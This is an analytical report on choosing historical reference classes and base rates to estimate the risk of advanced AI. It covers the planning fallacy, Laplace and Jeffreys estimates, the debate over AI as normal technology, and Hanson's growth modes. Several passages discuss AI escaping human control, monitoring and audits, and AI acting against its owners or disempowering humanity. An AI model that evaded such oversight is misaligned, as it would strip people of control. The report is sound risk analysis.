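# Which historical cases should advanced AI be compared with? Rival reference classes and the dispute over choosing among them

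## Reference classes, base rates and the outside view

A forecaster can estimate how likely an event is by looking at how similar events turned out. The past cases she treats as similar are the reference class, and the share of them that had the outcome in question is the base rate. Life insurers set their prices in roughly this way. The method is hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) because people disagree about which past events are similar. Some compare AI with electricity and others with the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, and these comparisons give very different starting estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

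Advanced AI here means any AI system that matches or beats human experts at most intellectual work and can complete long projects with little supervision. The definition leaves open whether such a system has aims of its own, because people who favour different reference classes tend to disagree about that.

### The inside view and the outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, gives the standard illustration, a passage the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team still needed to reach a complete draft. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, to recall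 other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing and say how long they had taken from a comparable stage. The expert said about 40% of them had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or over ten. He also judged Kahneman's team slightly below average in resources and potential. The work took about eight years.

The estimates on the slips of paper were the inside view, a forecast from a model of how the present case works, here the team's plan and its progress so far. The expert's recollection gave the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases that sets aside the details of the present one. Collins, in *The outside view*, adds a detail from Kahneman's later version of the story. Moments earlier, the expert had written down an estimate much like everyone else's, without thinking to use the record he knew.

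This is thin evidence, because it covers one project and the reference class was one man's memory of an unstated number of teams. Kahneman and Lovallo also round his 40% up to an even chance of failure. Experiments with students give firmer support. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Among the 33 whose finishing dates were recorded, the average prediction was 33.9 days and the average result was 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished by the date they had predicted for the case in which everything went as badly as possible. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on an online forum, reports a starker result from a 2002 chapter by the same three psychologists. Japanese students expected to finish their essays an average of 10 days before the deadline, but finished 1 day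 before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it, on average, 1 day before the deadline.

People can know the base rate and still ignore it. Buehler and his co-authors tested what would make people use it, with 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete an hour's work on a computer. A control group, which only made a prediction, expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished, but this did not help, and they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also worked out the finishing date their usual habits implied and wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

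Linking the record to the task removed the students' lean towards optimism, but it did not make individual predictions more accurate or help anyone to tell which students would be quick. The typical miss, early or late, was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the control group. The inside view was also informative. In the thesis study, students who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.77), even though about 70% of the students missed the date they had predicted.

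This suggests using both views. Lovallo and Kahneman set out a procedure for doing so in 2003, and Collins quotes it at length. The planner picks a reference class and lays out the distribution of its outcomes. She guesses where her project falls in that distribution and estimates how reliable such guesses are, as a correlation between 0 and 1. The lower the correlation, the further she moves her guess towards the class average. In their example, a studio executive expects a film to take $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and the correlation is 0.6. They arrive at an estimate of $62 million.

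The arithmetic appears to be reversed. They compute 95 + 0.6 × (40 − 95), which would move a perfectly reliable guess, with a correlation of 1, all the way to the average of 40 and leave a worthless one at 95. Their stated rule is that a less reliable guess should move further towards the average, which gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. The slip doesn't affect the underlying idea, which is to start from the base rate and move away from it only as far as one's accuracy in such matters warrants. For advanced AI, it is hard to see how anyone could measure that accuracy, since there is no stock of past forecasts about the long-run effects of such systems to score.

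People have used the terms "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely since 1993. Both LessWrong and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* note that the terms now have several senses, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace them with more precise ones. This report uses only the narrow senses defined above.

### The reference class problem

The outside view works best when there are many similar, well-measured past cases. Collins describes a database of large construction projects, built by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, in which cost forecasts were typically off by 44% for rail, 33% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. A city planning a tram line can use such figures to correct its budget, as Edinburgh did. But choosing a class can be difficult even in business. Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a manager who wants to build a plant for olefins (raw materials for plastics)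 with a new processing technology. Other chemical plants that were the first to use a new process may be a better comparison than existing olefin plants, her instinctive choice, because the new technology may affect the result more than the product does. They advise choosing a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that the cases are truly comparable.

Those two demands conflict, as an example with invented figures shows. A 60-year-old woman smokes. An insurer has one-year records for 10,000 women of her age, 60 of whom died, and for 5,000 smokers of all ages, 100 of whom died. Her chance of dying this year is 0.6% by the first record and 2% by the second. Both counts are correct, and she belongs to both classes. The insurer could look up 60-year-old women who smoke, but suppose it has only 40 on file and none died. The best-matched class then gives a risk of zero, which nobody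 would believe. She also works on a fishing boat, and her mother lived to 95. Each of these facts defines another class with another rate.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event settles which rate to use. The modern literature goes back to Hans Reichenbach's twentieth-century work on the foundations of probability. Most philosophers have treated the problem as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in some class with a given outcome. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that rival views have versions of it as well, whether they take probabilities to be ratios of equally possible outcomes, degrees of support that evidence lends to a claim, physical tendencies, or degrees of belief.

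The last of these matters most for AI, because someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% is usually reporting a credence, or degree of belief. If she wants that number to be based on evidence, she still has to choose a reference class, because she has to decide which past frequencies should guide it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees with Hájek that calling a probability a credence does not explain which facts ought to constrain it. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The future of humanity under advanced AI is an individual case, so statistical rules for choosing or combining classes would not solve the problem there, even if they are useful.

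David Manheim, a forecaster with experience in prediction tournaments, argues in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that a forecaster chooses a reference class using a model of the world she already holds. His example is how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Male life expectancy in the country is 68. In Kim's family, a brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist would prefer to look at dictators, then narrow the class to dictators of small countries, and then to those of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme. Each step makes the comparison more apt but leaves fewer cases, and Kim is the only member of the last class.

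The student experiments give little help with this. The economist Robin Hanson takes them as a reason to forecast the distant future from reference classes too. Yudkowsky replied, according to LessWrong's summary, that people's optimism about this year's Christmas shopping, which another of the experiments measured, closely resembles their optimism about last year's, whereas the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture much less. He called the resulting quarrel "reference class tennis". His reply seems right about what the experiments cover, since they show that people neglect a record whose relevance nobody disputes but don't show what to do when relevance is disputed.

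### From a count to a probability

If k of the n cases in a forecaster's chosen class had the outcome, the raw base rate is k/n. This estimate is unreliable when there are few cases, as the insurer's 40 smokers showed. It gives a probability of zero to an outcome that has not yet happened and a probability of one to an outcome that has happened every time.

The usual remedy treats the underlying rate as unknown. Before looking at the record, the forecaster sets a prior, which spreads her belief over every possible rate from 0 to 1. She then updates the prior on the record and uses the average of the result as her probability for the next case. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally credible, gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 1, which gives (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), the Jeffreys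 estimate.

| Record | Raw share | Jeffreys | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 75% | 66.7% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 30.2% | 30.4% |

Both formulas in effect add imaginary cases to the real ones. Laplace's adds two, one with the outcome and one without, while Jeffreys's adds a single case split evenly between the two. The prior therefore matters most when real cases are few. Under the Jeffreys formula, the imaginary case carries half the weight when there is one real case, an eleventh when there are ten, and about 1% when there are a hundred. The two formulas give nearly the same estimate when the outcome has occurred a fair number of times, as in the last row. When it has never occurred, both estimates shrink as cases accumulate, but Laplace's stays close to double Jeffreys's.

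Both priors also start from an average of 50%, which someone may reasonably find absurd for a disaster. If her prior is worth ten imaginary cases and averages 1%, then observing no disasters in ten real cases gives her an estimate of (0 + 0.1)/(10 + 10), or 0.5%. Three defensible priors therefore give estimates of 0.5%, 4.5% and 8.3% from the same ten cases.

Changing the prior cannot correct for a badly chosen reference class. The calculation assumes that the next case is drawn from the same population as the earlier ones, and people dispute whether this is true of AI.

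### Which catastrophe, and which classes

A count also needs a fixed outcome, and people arguing about AI often switch between three. Extinction is the death of every member of a group, which in the case of AI is humanity. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of a group's control over its own future, whether or not its members survive, so every case of extinction is also a case of disempowerment. Mass harm is death, injury or ruin on a very large scale. A society can lose a third of its people to an epidemic and still govern itself, or lose its independence for good with few deaths.

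The same record can yield different probabilities for mass harm, disempowerment and extinction. If 14 of 20 groups in past cases suffered mass harm, 6 lost control of their future, and 1 of those 6 died out, the Jeffreys estimates are 69% for mass harm, 31% for disempowerment and 7% for extinction. Two people could therefore count correctly from this record and still disagree about whether the "risk of catastrophe" is high or low, because they mean different outcomes.

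As for the classes themselves, Manheim remarked in 2020 that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least a dozen. He guessed that Hanson would pick supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much capital, a class that AI leaves as soon as the money arrives. Yudkowsky, he thought, might pick the evolution of intelligence, speeded up. Five candidates cover most of the ground:

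- General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions.
- The industrial revolution was the shift from hand production to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century.
- The arrival of a more capable species covers cases in which one species, humans above all, moved into the territory of others that it could outcompete or kill.
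- Contact between technologically unequal societies covers first meetings, and what came after them, between peoples with very different tools, weapons and organisation.
- The emergence of human intelligence is a single event, in which one line of apes acquired language, cumulative culture and eventually control over much of the planet.

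## AI as a tool and a general-purpose technology

People who class AI with electricity, computers and the internet usually expect it to change the economy over decades, as those technologies did, and expect humans to stay in control of it. History is a fairly good guide to how fast such technologies spread, but a much poorer one to whether people could lose control of them, because no other technology in the class could choose what to do.

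### The definition and the case of electricity

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard account of general-purpose technologies in 1995. Such a technology prompts further inventions, which then make the original worth improving. For example, cheap electricity made refrigerators and lifts worth designing, and sales of these gave power companies a reason to build better generators.

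Current AI fits this definition reasonably well. A single language model can summarise a contract, translate a letter and write computer code. Newer models do these tasks better, and software firms build products on them. How much AI will add to growth is less clear. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised output per hour but not its long-run growth rate, with the dynamo and the microscope, their examples of technologies with longer-lasting effects on growth. They call AI's effect on the process of innovation a crucial open question. The answer also matters for the choice of reference class, because a technology that speeds up research, including research on itself, might not affect the economy on the same timetable as earlier technologies.

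The economic historian Paul David worked out that timetable for electricity in 1990, and Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises his figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. It took about forty years from the start of the electrical age for motors to supply half of that power. Between 1919 and 1929, growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) rose by five percentage points, and David linked the increase to the installation of electric motors.

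The delay had more to do with the design of factories than with the quality of the motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Early adopters often replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, so little else changed. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. But few owners wanted to scrap an old plant that still made money.

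Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025), citing the historian Nicholas Crafts, dates the gains to after 1830, some six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for putting AI in this class. It argues against accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant here, since the essay calls electricity and the internet normal too.

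*AI as Normal Technology* describes today's AI as a tool. It predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. It also argues that people should keep control of AI, and that they can do so without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

The prediction rests on an account of how inventions reach the economy. Researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, and the products then diffuse, with individuals trying them before organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives examples, measures and obstacles along the way:

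| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Capable systems can still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
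| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

The essay's example of crowding is that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were neglected for many decades. The gap between capability and reliability matters because a product has to work nearly every time. A food delivery app that succeeded on 80% of orders would be useless, however impressive its technology. Passing the bar exam is also weak evidence that a system can do a lawyer's job, because that job does not consist of answering exam questions.

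Safety concerns slow adoption further. The essay cites a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a rival group of forecasters at AI Futures Project, quotes this example. Narayanan and Kapoor had also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

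These delays could also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that developers have already trained their models on most of what the internet offers, so AI now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people have adopted it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen on real roads with real passengers. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that each round of AI progress would then have to wait until the previous one was in wide use.

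The case for human control is a separate argument that depends on a distinction between capability and power. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain this distinction in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power is the ability to modify one's environment. A system that can plan a chemistry experiment has a capability. It gains power only if someone lets it order the materials and direct the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can keep limiting power, partly because firms have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight.

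*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) opposes requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes, because the approver would start approving actions without checking them, or a competitor would drop the step. It favors audits before release, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, automatic shut-offs, and limiting each system to the access its task requires. It also doubts that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that both predictions are already false or soon will be.

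Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to forecast how fast AI will spread, but they deny that AI risk has any useful reference class and give no probability of catastrophe. Anyone who infers a low probability from the history of electricity is going further than they do.

### What the class's record implies

Economists have no agreed list of general-purpose technologies. A short list contains steam power, electricity, the computer and the internet. None of these caused human extinction, and with 0 cases in 4, the Jeffreys estimate of the probability that another such technology would is 10%. A longer list could add farming, metalworking, writing, the wheel, the ocean-going sailing ship, printing, the railway and the internal combustion engine. With 0 cases in 12, the estimate falls to 3.8%, and with 0 in 24 it would fall to 2%.

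The estimate falls from 10% to 2% only because people apply the label "general-purpose technology" more freely, not because they have learned anything new about AI. The formula also treats the entries as independent cases, even though some overlap. Early railways, for example, were largely an application of the steam engine. And if any of these technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be left to make the list, so any forecaster will count zero extinctions, whatever the true rate.

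For the other outcomes, the answer depends on whose losses count and how much of each harm to attribute to the technology. The table uses the list of 12, defines mass harm as at least a million deaths, and includes only the clearest cases.

| Outcome | Clear cases | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | None | 3.8% |
| Disempowerment of humanity as a whole | None | 3.8% |
| Disempowerment of some peoples | Farming, sailing ships, railways | 27% |
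| Mass harm | Metalworking, sailing ships, railways, combustion engines | 35% |

Farmers displaced foragers across much of the world. Sailing ships carried European settlers to the Americas and Australia and made the Atlantic slave trade possible. Railways brought settlers and soldiers onto the lands of the Plains peoples in North America, and later supplied the armies of the First World War. Metal weapons killed people in most earlier large wars, and forces in the Second World War relied on tanks, lorries and bombers.

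In all these cases people did the harm and the technology increased its scale. Someone who counts only harms that a technology caused without human intent could reasonably find mass harm in 0 of the 12 cases, which gives an estimate of 3.8%. Counting every technology that helped to wage a large war might include all 12, since armies need food, written orders and wheels, and would raise the estimate to 96%. Even the lower estimate is no evidence that people will refrain from using a powerful tool against one another.

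The finding that none of the twelve technologies disempowered humanity has a different weakness. A steam engine cannot take control of anything, so the finding is good evidence about AI only if AI resembles the earlier technologies in this respect. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, or that people can ensure that it does. Their critics disagree, and the finding cannot settle the dispute because anyone who applies it to AI is already assuming the resemblance.

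### How fast AI is spreading

The claim about speed is easier to test. Narayanan uses figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used AI rarely. It took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which translates into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that people produce about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it. The essay adds that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, so by some measures AI may have spread more slowly than the PC.

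AI Futures Project replies with 2024 and 2025 figures for particular professions. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and in a survey of government employees, 51% used it daily or several times a week. AI Futures Project argues that the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive users, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions. For example, a doctor can use a chatbot without asking anyone, even though the hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool.

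These surveys show very rapid early adoption. They don't measure how long people use AI for, or whether hospitals and law firms have reorganised around it, and with electricity that kind of reorganisation took forty years. In 2024, AI was used for under 5% of working hours, roughly the share of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1899. AI reached that level in under two years, while electric motors took nearly twenty. The two shares measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the early stages of adoption are much faster this time. It doesn't show whether the later stages will be faster too.

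Software may be the first test of those later stages. The essay argued that even with more general models, developers still had to write large amounts of product code by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this false a year later, and reports that Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code.

The wider economy had changed much less by May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is evidence against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast that AI would start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, mostly inside the companies that build it. On that view, the rest of the economy could look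 ordinary until quite late.

### Whether gradual change means control

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of the argument about speed, and grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. It objects to the inference that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. Slow adoption, it argues, is evidence about the institutions that adopt a technology and reveals little about the technology itself. A change could take decades and still be different in kind, and the paper argues that this one will be, because earlier technologies complemented human thought and AI imitates it.

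The objection seems correct. Electrification was slow because factory buildings last a long time and managers had to learn new ways of working. It would have been just as slow if electric motors had been able to act against their owners. So even if David's account is entirely correct, it gives forecasters no evidence about whether people can control AI.

The critique uses chess as evidence that AI will outgrow its users. After IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and maintained until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best computers alone. According to the critique, the human had stopped contributing by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because speed of calculation decides the result. The critique answers with protein structure prediction, where accuracy had levelled off at about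 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and where people's slowness had not been the obstacle. That is a fair counterexample to the idea that human performance is usually close to the limit, although one scientific problem can't show how many others are like it.

AI Futures Project also disputes the supposed speed limit on learning. Self-driving software took two decades to learn to drive, but teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice, so the limit lay in how much the software learned from each hour on the road. Future systems may learn more from less experience. They may not need slow-moving industries to adopt them either, because the most important adopters in the group's forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

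The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring might work indefinitely on systems that stay as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and would use the same methods to buy time with systems near human level. It doubts that they would work on much more capable systems, and compares the problem to espionage. A company can protect itself from ordinary criminals with good passwords and spam filters, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own staff secretly work for the enemy. The disagreement over control is therefore largely about how capable AI will become, which the history of electricity cannot help predict.

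In the same reply, AI Futures Project argues against treating a risk as negligible because it has no clear base rate. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising case numbers, while "base-raters" doubted the worst scenarios because the world seldom changes that quickly. The growthers were right. One success chosen in hindsight doesn't show that extrapolation usually beats base rates, and Cowen noted evidence that base-rate thinking often does better than experts. AI Futures Project anticipates this objection and claims only that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent.

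Other critics object to the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a hypothetical future in which conscious machine minds have legal rights, and claims that nothing like them has shared the Earth with humans since the Neanderthals. Whether AI will be conscious is a separate dispute, but the post shows that someone can accept the label "technology" and still compare AI with another species.

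### The reply on misuse

Thompson accepted the essay's argument that AI would affect jobs slowly, but he did not share its calm view of the dangers. He argued that AI's abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. They say their case on misuse always depended instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

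Their main example is software security. For years, automated tools have found flaws in programs at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders had the same software and better access to the systems being tested. The authors apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act on each of these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

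They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, much as a 15-year-old could knock major websites offline in the internet's early years. They still prefer investing in defences to restricting models, because models that anyone can download trail the most capable ones by only months. If that gap is as short as they believe, restrictions alone would gain little time. They also acknowledge that the American government has done badly at this kind of preparation, so it is unclear whether defenders could use that time well.

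This reply concerns people who misuse AI. Kapoor and Narayanan still rely on humans limiting a system's power to guard against the danger that it might act on its own account, and those limits may be getting harder to maintain. A day after answering Thompson, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found the claim misleading in several ways, partly because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. But they also accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Firms that want to benefit from such agents have to let them act for longer without supervision, which increases the agents' power in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense of the word.

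## The industrial revolution: who gained, who lost and who held power

If AI agents can do more and more human work without supervision, comparing AI with a single invention, such as the electric motor, may understate its effects. The industrial revolution changed how most people earned a living, how fast the economy grew and which states could defeat others in war. People who compare AI with it disagree mainly about whether humans would be in the position of the workers, who eventually gained, or the horses, whose work lost its value.

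### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson argued for the wider comparison in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). World output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, and he saw no technology from those years that had visibly changed the rate. Improving one part of an economy brings diminishing returns, because the other parts limit the gains. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect almost every part at once. Hanson thinks only the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution have had effects that broad since humans appeared.

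*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson treats history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate. His simpler model adds four quantities, each with its own doubling time, so that a faster-growing one starts small and eventually outgrows the rest. His preferred model uses three such quantities.

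| Mode | Doubling time, simpler model | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years |

Hanson could not say what the 58-year mode was, and suspected that it only smoothed a slow change from farming to industry. His preferred model drops it and combines an old economy x with a new economy y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two are simply added, and a higher value makes the change sharper. Hanson's estimate for farming is 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and workers. His estimate for industry is 0.094, which means that the old and new economies helped each other and the change was gradual. In the model that change is still under way, so the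 modeled doubling time for industry is shorter than the observed 15 years.

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next acceleration will be about as large as earlier ones. In the preferred model, the doubling time fell by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each change. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. The simpler model gives a range from under three weeks to four years, because it includes the smaller accelerations on either side of the 58-year mode.

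Hanson's 2008 article puts the next doubling time at between a week and a month, but the figures beside that range imply three weeks to three months. He starts from a doubling time of 15 years and expects growth to become 60 to 250 times as fast. The published range fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years better.

The precise figure of "one to two weeks" rests on only three past accelerations, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted 35-fold output growth over the next century and the preferred model predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred model estimated the doubling time under industry well but put industry's arrival about forty years too late. Dates for the next transition are also unreliable. If industry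 had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next growth mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

Open Philanthropy has published a different reading of the record, in which growth has tended to speed up as the economy has grown, so separate modes aren't needed to explain it. In the EA Forum discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who models this history says the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to be clearly better than informal argument. Both readings make much faster growth a serious possibility, but neither gives a reliable forecast of when it would start.

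### What faster growth implies about catastrophe

A growth rate measures how fast an economy's output rises, not who receives the output or who makes the decisions. An economy of machines could in principle double every two weeks after the last human had died. Even where people survive, growth need not improve their lives. DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, a reading list for his economic history course, that people became shorter, sicker and more unequal when they took up farming. For thousands of years, better technology fed more people without making most of them better off.

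*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related point with the example of a bomb. To learn whether a 100-megaton explosion over New York would kill all humans, one should work out what the explosion would do. The slower pace of past economic transitions would not help answer the question. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic had no other basis for estimating rates of change. He may be right, but a good estimate of the rate would not show whether people could control what was growing.

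The extrapolation bears on how long people would have to notice a problem. By Hanson's 2008 figures, if the transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would double annually within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he has since argued for a longer transition of about a decade, which would give ordinary testing enough time to reveal AI systems that don't do what their owners want.

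### Living standards in Britain

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845, at the end of a long period in which the economy had grown but their real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) had hardly risen. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) gives the figures.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

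Between the late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%, while labour's share fell from about 60% to around half. Labour's share had recovered by 1900, but someone who started work in 1780 would have been dead or very old by the time wages began to catch up.

Allen explains both the stagnation of wages and their later recovery with one mechanism. New technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the new methods, wages rose in line with productivity. The recovery therefore depended on capital making each worker more valuable to an employer. It is unclear why wages would recover if the new capital could do the work without workers.

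Other historians dispute Allen's account. Allen reports that Gregory Clark finds faster wage growth and slower output growth, which would make workers the main winners, but he rejects Clark's figures. Crafts accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy. But he finds that wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, so labour's share of income changed little. He concludes that workers fell behind because their living costs rose faster than the prices of their products. If so, the period would not be a case of machines taking income from labour. Bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain kept food expensive then, which fits Crafts's explanation. Allen thinks such events may have been incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them.

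Wages also leave out the effects of crowding and disease. In the 1840s the statistician William Farr calculated that life expectancy at birth was 45 years in largely rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool. Historians have also used the recorded heights of soldiers and convicts to measure childhood nutrition. They generally find that average height fell for part of the period, though they disagree about when. The height records are less reliable than Farr's figures, because taller men may have stayed out of the army when civilian jobs paid well. Height, life expectancy and incomes all rose greatly in the following century.

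### Power at home and abroad

British workers had little political power while this was happening. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800 and lifted the ban in 1824, but unions had no secure legal status until the 1870s. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class but to few workers. Many working men in the towns gained it in 1867 and many in the countryside in 1884. Nearly all men could vote from 1918, and women could vote on the same terms from 1928.

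Real wages in Britain had been rising for more than two decades when many urban working men got the vote in 1867, so workers can't have won those first gains by voting for them. It seems more likely that wages rose because employers needed workers. That need also gave workers a way to press for political rights, since a strike could hurt an employer who couldn't run his factory without them.

Industrialization widened the military gap between states. Industrial countries could make modern rifles and artillery in large numbers, move armies by rail and send steam gunboats up rivers. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed about 10,000 opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. These advantages helped industrial states conquer much of the non-industrial world, where many people lost their independence long before their incomes rose.

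Two transitions, farming and industry, are too few to give a useful base rate. Humanity survived both, and the Jeffreys estimate for extinction is as high as 17% only because there are so few cases. For disempowerment, one could look at what happened to peoples who kept to the older way of life. Farmers permanently took most of the foragers' land. Many colonies later regained their independence, so the industrial transition counts as disempowerment only if several generations of foreign rule qualify as a lasting loss. The estimate for disempowerment is 50% if only the farming transition counts and 83% if both do.

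It is also unclear how long such delays would last in a faster transition. Wages stalled for about sixty years, roughly the time world output took to double in that period. If the lag depends on the pace of growth, it might be very short in an economy that doubled every few weeks. But if it depends on how fast people can organise, retrain and change the law, the economy could grow enormously before most people shared in the gains.

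### Workers or horses

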